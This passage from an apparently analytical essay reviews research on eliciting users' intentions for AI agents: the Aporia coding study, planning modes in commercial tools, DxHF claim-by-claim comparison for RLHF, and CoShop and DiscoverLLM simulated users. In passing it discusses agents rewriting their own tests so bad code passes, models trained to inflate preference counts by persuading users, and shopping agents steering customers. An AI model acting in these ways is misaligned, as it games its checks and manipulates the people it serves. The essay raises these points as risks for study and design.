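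A conflict may also mean either that the participant misunderstood the design or that the agent wrote faulty code for a design the participant understood. The open papers in the example look like a coding fault, since the code lacked a check at the address that served the file. Aporia could therefore have reduced conflicts through its questions, which made people think, or through its tests, which caught errors. The study can't separate these effects because it compared the complete system with Claude Code. It also didn't test Claude Code with instructions to interview the programmer first, which would have been a simpler alternative to building a new tool.

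The code also contained policies that participants did not describe. For example, one participant did not mention how the software ranked reviewers, but the code listed them alphabetically. Such omissions averaged 1.7 per participant with Aporia and 2.6 with Claude Code, a difference that could be due to chance. These omissions matter as much for oversight as the conflicts do, because they include behaviour that the programmer may never have considered.

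The researchers also asked participants how confident they were that the software matched their intentions, before and after they had described it in detail. The two ratings were strongly correlated with Aporia (0.70) and weakly correlated with Claude Code (0.26). Kasibatla and colleagues take this as a sign that Aporia's users had already thought their designs through. But the correlation would have been perfect even if everyone's confidence had fallen by the same amount, because it shows only whether the more confident people stayed the more confident ones. With 14 people, chance could also explain the difference between the two correlations.

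Participants' comments support the interpretation better. Seven expressed doubts about their Claude Code solution while describing it, and the researchers saw nothing similar with Aporia. One realised only during the survey that papers have many statuses, each of which might need its own access rules, and regretted approving the agent's plan too quickly.

None of this shows that the software made with Aporia was better. A programmer can understand a bad rule, and no expert judged whether the rules suited a conference. The result also may not apply to people who can't program. The participants could read the code that Aporia pointed to and test the software by hand, whereas the owner of a news site would have to rely on the questions alone.

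### How much thought each answer received

A standard workload questionnaire found no significant differences between Aporia and Claude Code, even though Aporia involved three times as many decisions. Participants rated mental demand at 2.50 with Aporia and 2.43 with Claude Code, effort at 1.86 and 2.14, and frustration at 1.79 and 1.43. A study of this size could miss a moderate difference. Because everyone had 25 minutes for each task, it also can't show whether people would choose to spend longer answering questions, or how they would feel after a whole day of it. Several participants complained about waiting for Aporia, and two preferred the smoother flow of Claude Code.

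Part of the explanation may be that some answers took little thought. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions, much like the participant in the website trial who accepted recommended options. Yes-or-no questions may make this even easier because each contains only one proposal. Four participants found some questions irrelevant, and one of them called questions "too detailed" at some points and "too obvious" at others.

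The detail view helped some participants answer more carefully, and five used its references to the code. In one case, Aporia showed that the software already limited each paper to three reviewers. The participant would normally have answered no to the question, but decided to follow the existing limit. That was reasonable if someone had set the limit on purpose, but if it was left over from an earlier version, the reference made it look like a deliberate decision.

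### A list that people can revise

Participants liked the Decision Bank more than any other part of Aporia, rating its usefulness at 4.4 out of 5 on average. Ten said it helped them keep track of their decisions. With Claude Code, several struggled to find or remember their decisions because these were scattered through a long conversation. One participant also used the Bank to check that decisions did not conflict. Checking for conflicts becomes harder as the list grows, since 30 decisions make 435 pairs.

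Three participants changed a decision during the study. Two reversed an answer within seconds because they had misunderstood the question, and the third came back later to add a qualification. They could make these small corrections only because entries in the Decision Bank stay open, unlike finished nodes in the website tree.

Changing direction was harder. One participant was nervous about changing the goal and felt that Aporia was hard to steer once it had started, whereas Claude Code handled changes partway through well. Others lost track of which decisions were already in the code, because new questions appeared before Aporia had implemented their earlier answers. An editable record therefore also needs to show which version of each decision the software currently follows.

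The Decision Bank is a flat list, and several participants did not know which questions to answer first or when they had answered enough to start building. A tree would have reduced these problems. Kasibatla and colleagues suggest arranging the questions from broad choices down to details, grouping past decisions by goal, and showing when the main decisions about a feature are complete. The website tree already goes from broad choices to details and has a clear end. If it also let users change earlier answers, the system would have to find every later question, test and piece of code that depended on a changed answer.

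### Attaching a test to each decision

Tests can check that the program follows a recorded decision. If the Decision Bank contains the entry "reviewers cannot see authors' names", a test can log in as a reviewer, open a paper and check that no authors' names appear. Anyone who later sees the test fail can trace the failure to that decision.

Participants were lukewarm about the tests, rating them 3.3 out of 5. Eleven said they did not always engage with the tests from either assistant, and one explained that it was hard to verify whether a test was itself correct. The tests leave the original problem in place, because the same model that might misunderstand a decision also writes the test for it. If the model makes the same mistake in the code, the test will pass despite it. Five participants used the tests more simply, reading their names and descriptions as a list of things to try by hand.

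Aporia sometimes found flaws in its tests, but the researchers did not let it edit them, to preserve the user's decisions. This makes sense because an agent that can rewrite its tests can make bad code pass. But a test is only the model's interpretation of a decision. For example, a programmer who is thinking of reviews still in progress might answer no when asked whether authors can see reviews. A test that always forbids access would match that answer but still be wrong, because authors need to read the reviews after the conference accepts or rejects their papers.

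Kasibatla and colleagues suggest that Aporia should ask the user a new question when it finds such a flaw. This would also help with other decisions that come up only during the work. One participant decided to exclude reviewers who had mentored or funded a paper's authors, although the software stored no information about either. The rule was clear and sensible, but nobody could implement it without first deciding whether to collect that information. If the questions stopped when coding started, the agent would have to drop the rule or invent a substitute.

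The commercial coding tool Kiro has a feature similar to Aporia's tests. As Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests* explains, the tool turns written requirements into properties, general rules that should hold for every input. It then generates hundreds or thousands of random cases to try to break each rule. For the conference software, a property might be that no user without a role in a paper can open it. When a case breaks the rule, the tool reduces it to the smallest example that still fails, so the cause is easier to see.

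When a test fails, the user can have Kiro change the code, the test or the requirement. Changing the requirement makes sense if the original decision was wrong or incomplete. The tests are optional by default, however, and a test that checks too weak a rule will pass even when the software works incorrectly.

### Planning modes in commercial tools

Most of the main coding agents now have a planning mode, where they study the existing code and propose a plan before changing anything. Claude Code's version normally blocks edits to the source code until the user approves the plan. According to Anthropic, the user can also edit the plan directly or tell the agent to keep planning. The agent can ask up to four multiple-choice questions at a time, each with two to four options, and Anthropic advises developers who build on it to add an "Other" option for free text. Cursor's *Plan Mode* and the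 planning mode in Google's Gemini CLI follow much the same sequence. Google introduced its version in March (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026, *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*).

Some of the makers' advice is for people who can't yet say what they want. OpenAI's *Best practices* for its Codex agent suggests that users with only a rough idea ask the agent to interview them and challenge their assumptions before it writes any code. In Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, users who can't answer a planning question can ask for a recommendation and an explanation of the trade-offs. In its documentation, Microsoft also tells them to check that the finished plan includes its assumptions and unresolved choices.

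These planning modes differ from Aporia mainly in that they ask a few questions and then present a whole plan for approval, while Aporia's user approves one decision at a time. Reading a plan takes less time than answering dozens of questions, but it is easy to approve one without noticing a missing rule, as the participant who overlooked the papers' statuses found. If the result is wrong, Cursor recommends undoing the changes, making the plan more specific and running it again. This works well when the mistake is visible and the changes are easy to undo.

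Kiro keeps a more detailed record in its *Specs*, three linked files covering the requirements, design and tasks, and users can comment on exact passages. Kiro can also analyse the requirements for problems such as missing edge cases, then ask the user about them. According to Kiro, each question shows the requirements involved, explains the issue in plain language and offers a choice of fixes, and the user can type a different answer. The analysis takes minutes because it checks how the requirements affect one another, which Aporia's users had to do for themselves. The faster *Quick Spec* option asks its questions at the start, then generates all three files without stopping for approval. Kiro recommends it for prototypes and for features that the user understands well.

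The same tools also let programmers avoid questions. Claude Code now starts most interactive sessions in auto mode, which encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to clarify, although the agent still asks when the user's prompt calls for it. A programmer who wants to make the decisions must therefore switch to planning mode or ask for questions. In VS Code, Autopilot mode automatically answers questions that would otherwise hold up the work, as *Manage approvals and permissions* explains. This is convenient for routine jobs, but the session's history may then include answers from the software instead of the person responsible for the result.

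## Comparing long answers claim by claim

Planning tools split up the decisions a programmer makes before the work starts. Splitting might also help people choose the better of two finished answers from an AI system. Reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on such choices, and the annotators who make them may have to compare two long texts from memory. *WebGPT* (2021), about a model that answers questions by searching the web, described splitting these comparisons as a promising direction but unlikely to be straightforward. In *DxHF* (2025), Shi, Cheng and colleagues presented an interface that breaks both answers into short claims, and tested whether people judge better with it than with plain text.

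### From two texts to two lists

A program first cuts each answer into sentences. A language model, GPT-4o, then splits each sentence into claims that contain one piece of information. One of the paper's examples is a sentence about an actor who, besides his acting roles, has written and directed two short films and is developing his first feature. It becomes four claims:

- He has acting roles.
- He has written two short films.
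- He has directed two short films.
- He is developing his feature debut.

The model is instructed to use only words from the original, but splitting can still lose information. In one example, the sentence implies that a man wrote and directed the same two films, while the list of claims would also be true if he wrote two films and directed two others. In another example, about drivers, the list omits the words "That's why" and so loses the link to the reason. It also includes two nearly identical claims, that a driver must have "his or her own ideas" and must have "ideas" about what to do, so anyone counting claims would count this point twice.

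A second model rates each claim's relevance to the user's question from 0 to 1, and the interface shows less relevant claims in paler grey. The claims stay in their original order unless the annotator sorts them by relevance. The system draws a line between similar claims in the two answers and labels it with a keyword. Pointing at a claim highlights similar claims in the other answer. The annotator can also hide the lists and read only the original texts.

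With DxHF, the annotator still gives one overall preference at the end. Shi (2026) compares six feedback interfaces in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, and DxHF collects the same kind of choice as the plain side-by-side version. The AI system in training therefore gets no information about which claims determined the choice. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) describes an alternative in which people mark the passages they like and dislike in both answers before choosing between them. That is probably more work, but people select the passages themselves, and the feedback data includes their selections.

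### A simulation with careful and careless annotators

Shi and colleagues first simulated annotators on 50 pairs of answers. A language model scored how helpful each answer was, either as a whole or claim by claim. The probability that the simulated annotator chose answer A over answer B was:

P(A) = e^(β × s(A)) ÷ (e^(β × s(A)) + e^(β × s(B)))

Here, s is an answer's score, and β measures how closely the annotator's choices follow the scores. If A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.6, the annotator chooses A 50% of the time when β is 0, 55% when β is 1, and 88% when β is 10.

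All three versions with split answers agreed with existing human preferences more often than the version with whole texts when β was below 2. The version that used both relevance and links did best at every value of β. The advantage of splitting levelled off above a β of about 3. Shi and colleagues conclude that splitting helps most when people judge unreliably.

The scoring formula may offer a simpler explanation. The paper describes a split answer's score as the average of its claims' scores, but the printed formula adds them. Suppose each answer has ten claims, and each claim in A scores 0.2 higher than its counterpart in B. The averages differ by 0.2 but the totals differ by 2, so if scores are added, even an annotator with a β of 1 chooses A 88% of the time. Adding would make careless annotators look more reliable without improving anyone's judgement, and it would produce much the same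 pattern of early gains that level off. If the researchers did use averages, this explanation does not apply.

### The experiment with people

The main study had 160 participants, all native English speakers recruited online. Each made five comparisons with plain text and five with DxHF, and the researchers varied which came first. Participants' choices matched the existing preference labels 61.6% of the time with plain text and 66.3% with DxHF, a difference that chance would produce about 3% of the time. Each comparison took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF.

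That is one more match for every 21 judgements, which together take about six minutes longer. The extra time may explain some of the gain, since nobody asked participants to spend another 18 seconds on the plain texts. The study also used only ten pairs of answers, so a different ten might have given a noticeably different result.

The gain was larger, at 6.4 percentage points, when the researchers left out participants who had given the highest certainty rating, which left 138 people. If the two averages are comparable, the other 22 must have done about six points worse with claims than with plain text. That group is too small for a firm conclusion, but the result fits some of the comments. Several participants preferred plain text for simple questions, and one found the extra information distracting. Participants rated their certainty after using each interface, so using it could have affected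 their rating.

In a smaller experiment, 36 people made three comparisons with each of three interfaces: the full version, one without links, and one without the relevance shading.

| Version | Matches with the labels | Usefulness rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Full interface | 66.7% | 4.31 |
| Without links | 65.7% | 3.94 |
| Without relevance shading | 63.0% | 3.81 |

With 108 judgements per version, these percentages correspond to 72, 71 and 68 matches, so the links made a difference of one judgement and the shading a difference of four. People clearly found the full interface more useful, but this experiment gives little reason to think that either feature improved their choices. The experiment also does not test splitting itself, because it had no plain-text version.

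### What a match with the labels means

The labels come from a dataset that Anthropic published in 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains that paid workers chatted with a model and chose the better of two replies as they went along. Anthropic's researchers agreed with those choices only about 63% of the time. The workers also often preferred replies with web links that did not work, so a participant who correctly rejected a reply because of a dead link could be marked wrong.

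People do not always agree with themselves either. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The task was different, but the result suggests that 66.3% may be close to the highest score one could expect with labels like these. Clearer instructions and training can raise agreement. The annotators for *WebGPT*, who had a video and a detailed guide, agreed with one another 73% of the time.

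Shi and colleagues report that judgements also varied less with DxHF, which they see as a reduction in noise. They may be right, but if the shading draws everyone's attention to the same claims, people will agree more whether or not those claims are the important ones.

The researchers removed questions that required specialist knowledge, such as how a rock turns into a crystal, to make the test fair. The results therefore provide little evidence about the case that matters most for scalable oversight, where the annotator knows less about the subject than the AI system does.

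### The older research on splitting judgements

Shi and colleagues base their design on a principle from research on estimation. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students questions such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. About half the students estimated the answer directly. The others estimated the population, the percentage who smoked, how much each smoker used and so on, and the researchers calculated the total from those estimates.

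They measured error as a ratio, so an error of 2 means the estimate was double or half the true figure. In the first group of students, the median error on the tobacco question was 103.2 for direct estimates and 2.1 for split ones. The difference was smaller in two later groups, with errors of 18.0 for direct estimates and 7.4 for split ones in one group, and 9.0 and 5.7 in the other. Splitting made little or no difference to estimates of the number of families in the country, which students could already guess well. Splitting did worse than direct estimation in only one of 13 comparisons.

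Nineteen years later, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found that splitting was riskier than this suggested. They tested ten questions on 280 people, including these seven:

| Quantity (United States unless stated) | Average error, direct | Average error, split |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat production in bushels | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
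| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Number of presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |

Splitting reduced the error for five of the six quantities in the millions or higher, although two of those five improvements could be due to chance. It increased the error for three of the four smaller quantities, because errors multiply. If two estimates are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. Splitting therefore works only when the parts are easier to judge than the whole and the errors don't all go in the same direction. On the Argentine question, people disagreed about each part as much as about the total.

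Shi and colleagues cite the 1975 paper but not the 1994 paper, whose results give less reason to expect a benefit. Choosing the more helpful of two answers to an everyday question seems closer to estimating the number of presidents than the number of car accidents, because most people can do it reasonably well without breaking it into parts. DxHF also lacks the calculation that combined people's judgments of the parts in the estimation experiments. Its users must combine dozens of claims in their heads, and no obvious formula could do it for them, since one dangerous claim can outweigh ten useful ones.

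The effect on confidence may also differ. In the 1994 experiments, people who answered the split questions were less sure of their estimates, which slightly reduced their overconfidence. Some DxHF users, however, said it made them more confident. Reading a neat list of claims may not show people how little they know in the way that estimating each part does.

### What the separate claims leave out

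Shi and colleagues say that DxHF suits factual and practical comparisons but is a poor fit for judging the coherence, tone or style of a whole text. A letter of apology can contain every necessary statement and still sound cold because of its wording, which the claims may not preserve.

Coherence depends on how the parts of an answer relate to one another. Suppose an answer recommends a medicine in its second paragraph and warns against it in the sixth. Each claim could look reasonable alone, and DxHF would not connect them because it links only claims from different answers. Ought's judges had a similar problem with short quotations from film reviews.

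One participant warned that analysing the claims could be misleading without also reading the whole text. The interface keeps the original texts available, but the study does not report how often people read them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to worry that people may neglect them. Its 208 participants assessed an AI system's fact-checks, with the source documents one click away. They considered the documents the most useful information they had, but used them less when the system also gave a written explanation.

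### When an AI model chooses what people see

DxHF uses models to identify claims, rate their relevance to the question and match similar ones. A claim's relevance doesn't show whether it is true or important, so if someone asks how to remove a wine stain, a false claim about salt may appear in dark text while a warning about damage to wool appears in pale grey.

Other experiments show that such selections can mislead. *HoT* (2025) found that people checked AI answers nearly 25% faster when the model highlighted key facts, but the highlights tended to make them believe the answers were correct. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, people judging lists and summaries were less accurate with automatically selected passages than with the whole document, although that difference may be due to chance.

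The paper *Confirmation bias* suggests why checking an answer in pieces can fail. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. In the second of the paper's two experiments, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw an AI model's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of smaller questions to investigate, which the model had written and ranked by priority. This resembles DxHF's ranked claims, except that the participants had to find the evidence themselves.

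The lists did not help. People with them were right 73% of the time, people without them 74%, and the AI model 75%. Experts thought only about 40% of the model's questions were likely to lead to useful evidence. Research also made people in both groups more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, including those who earned an extra $15 for most correct answers. The researchers suggest that people became more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims behind it. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, so a person who checks its claims one by one may find mostly support.

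Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and they were also right 73% of the time. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two scored lower than almost all of those participants. The group is too small to show that people do better without AI help, but it does show that the help added little.

In the first experiment, 192 participants questioned a model before answering. As a possible remedy, half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not significantly improve their accuracy overall, but it helped when the model was wrong. DxHF has a similar advantage because it presents two answers without indicating which is better.

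That restraint seems to matter. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people different kinds of help in judging whether a sentence was accurate, using 280 sentences on which their AI fact-checker was unsure. Without help, people were right 69.3% of the time. Search results and quotations from sources raised this to 73.3%, and did not make people less accurate when the fact-checker's verdict was wrong. Adding the fact-checker's claim-by-claim reasoning and its verdicts helped people more when it was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unassisted people when it was wrong.

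Once people had more practice, even the quotations stopped helping, and the fullest form of help made their judgements worse. Shi and colleagues had each participant make only five judgements with DxHF, so its benefit might also fade with experience.

Having annotators choose between responses before they see an AI's breakdown of them offers some protection. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators compared two responses and explained their preference before an AI model showed them which pieces of information each response contained, without giving a verdict. DxHF could likewise hide its claims until the annotator has read both texts and made a first choice. Recording the choices before and after the claims appear would also show how often the claims changed people's minds, and whether those changes were improvements.

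## Users who do not yet know what they want

People can often choose between two finished texts on a subject they have never thought about, because they can compare the texts directly. Questions about work that nobody has started are harder to answer. The simulated users in the website study could look up answers in a hidden document, but real users have no prepared answer to a question they have never considered.

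Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that most AI agents, and most tests of them, overlook users who do not yet know what they want. In their example, a new hiker asks an AI shopping agent for boots. The hiker can easily state a size, a price and a colour, but may not know that some boots run narrow, or that lug depth (the depth of the ridges on the sole) affects where they can walk safely. They can't answer if the agent asks what lug depth they want, but if it never mentions lug depth, they may buy the wrong boots even when the right pair is on the list, because they can't tell it from similar pairs. The paper connects this problem to scalable oversight, since a person who learns about a task while specifying it should also be better at checking the result.

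### Three kinds of feature

The user model, CoPref, starts with F, the set of all features that could matter. At turn t of the conversation, the user has views on only some of these, the set Sₜ. Earlier tests treated the user as an expert, for whom Sₜ equals F from the start, so an agent did best by asking as many questions as it could. In CoPref, Sₜ starts small, and a feature joins it only when the agent brings it up in a suitable way. At the end, the user judges the agent's suggestions only by the features in Sₜ.

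What counts as suitable depends on the kind of feature:

| Kind of feature | What the user needs first | What unlocks it | Example for boots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Nothing | A question, examples or an explanation | Price |
| Experience | To see some real options | Examples | How bulky the boots look |
| Credence | Some knowledge of the subject | A technical explanation | Lug depth |

The names come from economics, where they describe what a buyer needs to assess a product. In CoPref, a feature's kind can vary from person to person. An experienced hiker, for example, can state a lug depth immediately.

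This suggests an improvement to the website method, whose questioner explains further when a user replies DontKnow. A longer explanation may not help someone who can't describe the visual style they want, and they probably need to see some pages instead.

### Twenty-five people and a sweater

Saracay and colleagues tested the model by asking 25 people to imagine buying a sweater with an AI agent's help. The participants answered questions about ten features, such as price, neckline and material. For each, they could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Those who asked for help got it and could then answer again.

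None of the 25 people answered all ten questions without help, although seven had described themselves as very familiar with sweaters. Fourteen asked for only examples or only explanations, and the other eleven used both. Requested examples led to a preference in 85% of cases, and requested explanations in 75%. Gender was the only feature that everyone treated the same way. Requests for explanations were concentrated on a few features, such as shoulder style.

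The study shows that people can be unable to say what they want even in an ordinary piece of clothing, but it is less clear how much the help achieved. The researchers counted a preference as unlocked if the participant typed one in, which doesn't show that the person would give the same answer a week later or like the sweater. They had no comparison group that just heard the question twice, so some participants might have come up with an answer without help. Participants chose their own form of help, so we don't know whether examples would have worked for those who asked for explanations. The researchers also treated "I don't care" as a settled preference, so they may have missed people who said it because they didn't understand the question.

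### The shopping benchmark

The researchers then built CoShop, a test with 300 simulated shoppers, 100 each for clothes, films and books. Each shopper is looking for one item, the last one that a real person bought or rated highly. The test has four stages:

1. The agent talks with the shopper for up to five turns. It can search the catalogue and show up to ten items.
2. The agent searches the catalogue more thoroughly without the shopper.
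3. It writes a report recommending five items.
4. The shopper picks one, using only the features it now has views on.

The agent succeeds only if the shopper picks the target, so it must find the item and teach the shopper enough to recognise it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it was given all of a shopper's preferences in advance, but 27.6% of the time after a conversation with a shopper who had to develop those preferences. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% in an intermediate test, where a question was enough to unlock any feature, and 27.7% in the full test, where questions alone were no longer enough.

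| Model | Clothes | Films | Books | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% | 19% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% | 16% |

No model exceeded 56% in any domain. GPT-4.1 mini, one of the smaller models, had the best average and typically used all five turns of conversation. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns and relied more on searching alone. Extra searching has limited use when many items still fit the request.

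GPT-5.2 also wasted about a fifth of its questions asking shoppers to confirm something they had already made clear. For example, one shopper wanted a film with a strong adult female lead, and the model asked how strict that requirement was. All five models showed examples, but they often described only the features the shopper had already mentioned. None volunteered technical explanations, so credence features stayed locked throughout.

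Shoppers did not always choose the right item when an agent recommended it. GPT-5.2 included the target among its five clothing recommendations 65% of the time, but the shopper picked it only 56% of the time. When the researchers gave the shoppers full descriptions and all their preferences, the shoppers chose the target more often than the agents had ranked it first. Saracay and colleagues conclude that a well-informed user is a better judge than the agent. This is unsurprising in the simulation, because a fully informed shopper knows every relevant feature of the target.

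### Richer descriptions

To see whether better communication would help, the researchers kept the same models but replaced the agents' descriptions of example items with automatic ones that mentioned every feature in the catalogue. With GPT-4.1 mini, shoppers developed 61% of their preferences instead of 44%, and the average success rate rose from 36% to 46%. With gpt-oss-120b, success rose from 19% to 30%.

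The paper's detailed results show lower success in all six comparisons when the shoppers' past purchases or ratings were available, although the paper describes the gains as minimal. For GPT-4.1 mini on films, success fell from 46% to 24%.

The gains from richer descriptions may also be smaller with real people. The clothing catalogue has 77 features, and a simulated shopper can form a preference about every suitable feature a description mentions, while a person would skim the list. Adding two or three unfamiliar features to each example seems a more realistic way to use this result.

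### What the simulated shoppers leave out

Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that their shoppers are easier to work with than people, because they form a preference after a single suitable example or explanation and never forget it or change their minds.

Other design choices make the simulated shoppers harder to help. The researchers assigned features to the three kinds by comparing each person's past choices with the catalogue, and anything rare in the catalogue became a credence feature. This rule made the author's name a credence feature for all 100 book shoppers, so a simulated reader needs a technical explanation before it can name a favourite author, which a real reader can do immediately. Since no model volunteered explanations, the rule probably lowered the scores, especially for books. Another model had to identify which features each agent's question referred to, and it was right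 only 74% of the time.

The shoppers also accept only one item as correct, whereas a real person might be happy with any of several sweaters. Because the simulation fixes that item before the conversation starts, an agent can fail to discover what the shopper prefers but can't talk the shopper into preferring something else.

### Intentions that grow more specific

In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) study the same problem in writing and drawing. In their example, a user asks for an essay with a unique tone but can't say which tone. One draft feels too emotional and the next too distant. The user realises only after reading both that they want something personally revealing but emotionally restrained.

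Their simulated user has a tree of intentions that runs from broad to specific. "Includes an animal" might lead to "includes a pet", which might lead to "includes a cat". The user can discover an intention only after discovering the one above it, and can't ask for anything they haven't discovered. A user who hasn't yet discovered that they want a cat can't answer "What type of pet?", but suggesting a cat or drafting a poem about one reveals the preference. Near misses also count towards a discovery, because people learn from seeing what they don't want. Unlike the website tree, which lists topics for the system to cover, this tree represents what the user could come to want.

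Kim and colleagues used the simulated user to train two small models. They gave each reply one point for every intention it helped the user discover and subtracted up to one point for excessive length. In creative writing, the trained Qwen3-8B model scored 45.2 on discovery, compared with 39.0 when the same model was only given written instructions to help users discover their intentions. The gains were uneven, and the trained Llama model did no better than the original in technical writing.

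The comparisons also show that asking questions doesn't always help. CollabLLM, the earlier model whose training encouraged clarifying questions, scored below the untrained Llama model in all three domains. Written instructions also made Llama worse, because it mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. The same instructions helped Qwen in creative writing, where it offered concrete options.

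Seventy-five people then wrote a story, poem or personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the one with written instructions. If the groups were the same size, only one more person gave the trained model a rating that high than gave one to the original. Participants also rated their finished texts higher with the trained model. But some found its options overwhelming or standardised, and one complained that it removed an idea they had asked it to adjust.

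The researchers read all 75 conversations and found a real reversal of preference in only four. This supports their assumption that intentions mostly become more specific, at least during a writing task that took about 15 minutes and had no lasting consequences.

One participant wrote that the trained model "anticipated what I was thinking". The model may have uncovered a wish the person already had, or the person may have liked a suggestion and then felt they had wanted it all along. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may start with no direction, which gives the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting. Neither their simulation nor CoShop covers this case.

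### Preferences that form during questioning

Psychologists have studied for decades the possibility that people do not yet know what they want. Baruch Fischhoff raised it in a 1991 article, *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) argue in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* that consumers often lack well-defined preferences because they can process only so much information, and that they construct preferences when they need them, in ways that depend on the task.

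Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, describes an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Players chose between two bets and later gave the lowest price at which they would sell each one:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Win | Otherwise lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 11 in 12 | 12 chips | 24 chips |
| Riskier | 2 in 12 | 79 chips | 5 chips |

Both bets are worth nine chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. But 87% of those who chose the safer bet set a higher price on the riskier one. People seem to pay more attention to the odds when they choose and to the size of the prize when they set a price. If players had a fixed ranking of the two bets, they should have set a higher price on the one they chose.

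Economists suspected a flaw in such experiments, but the reversals persisted despite larger payoffs and several changes to the design. They disappeared only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

In another of Slovic's examples, people chose between two road-safety programmes, and 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled it in to make the two equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. A questioner that relies on choices may therefore give too much weight to whichever consideration seems most important, and too little to the others.

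Slovic applies these findings to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. People can still have settled preferences. The woman planning a week in Portugal knew that her mother could not manage stairs, and no wording of the question would have changed that. But *Knowing What You Want* (1988) warns that when people are unsure, questions can make their opinions look clearer and more coherent than they are, so a record of firm choices may include some that the user had little basis for.

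### Teaching and influencing

If a preference forms during the conversation, an agent that teaches the user also helps shape what the user wants. A shop's agent could explain only the features that expensive boots have, and the customer would leave preferring expensive boots even if every explanation were true.

Wording can affect people's preferences even when no one intends to mislead them. *The Association Between Patient-Reported Outcome Measurement Scores and Preference for Specific Interventions* cites a study in which words that emphasised novelty affected people's preference for robotic surgery. More neutral language reduced the effect.

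Training could make the problem worse. The reward in DiscoverLLM is safe in simulation because the tree of possible intentions is fixed. With real people, a developer would see only how many preferences users expressed, and a model could increase that number by talking them into some. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that training methods which assume fixed preferences can reward this kind of influence. It compares eight definitions of alignment that allow preferences to change, and finds that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious. One of the cautious definitions accepts only behaviour that is at least as good as doing nothing by every preference the person might have. According to *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), this definition would probably often recommend doing nothing.

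The best reply to the difficulty is that doing nothing also influences the user. A hiker who never learns that boots differ in width still buys boots of some width, which depends on the agent, the shop or chance. Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems can't avoid shaping preferences, so designers should decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. They propose several tests, including two they express mathematically.

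One test concerns conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, sense of identity and deeper values. If Dₜ measures that conflict at time t, the total over a period of T steps must stay below a limit ε:

D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … + γᵀD_T ≤ ε

Here, γ is at most 1, and a value below 1 gives later conflict less weight. An agent that persuaded a hiker on a tight budget to want luxury boots would add to the total. The other test is whether the person, looking back at the end, would prefer a readily available alternative to what happened.

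Both tests are sketches, since nobody can observe such conflict or regret directly and a system would have to estimate them. An agent could also pass the test of looking back by persuading the person, who judges with preferences that the agent helped to form. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want to limit manipulation and want preferences to rest on sound beliefs.

Medicine offers more practical guidance. Slovic cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who argued that doctors help construct their patients' preferences and should do so consciously, without dominating them. MacLean gave no simple rules for this, but *Shared Decision-Making*, a guide for clinicians, suggests that doctors hold back their recommendations until patients have shared their own thoughts, and that they leave the resulting preference open to review. A questioner could likewise ask what the user already thinks, then show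 varied examples without recommending one, and let the user revisit the answer later.

The system could also treat uncertain answers as tentative. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) finds that existing systems tend to settle on one interpretation of what the user wants and act on it. It suggests tracking which intentions are active, tentative or no longer relevant, so users can go back to an earlier idea.

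Telling users what is influencing them may also help. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic write in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (2006) that people are more likely to learn what they want if they understand what is shaping their conclusions. A shopping agent could say why it mentioned lug depth and whether the shop earns more from boots with deeper lugs.

Many people would probably accept this kind of teaching more readily than persuasion. In the survey reported in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. People who want to decide for themselves still need to know how their options differ, for example that boots come in different widths.

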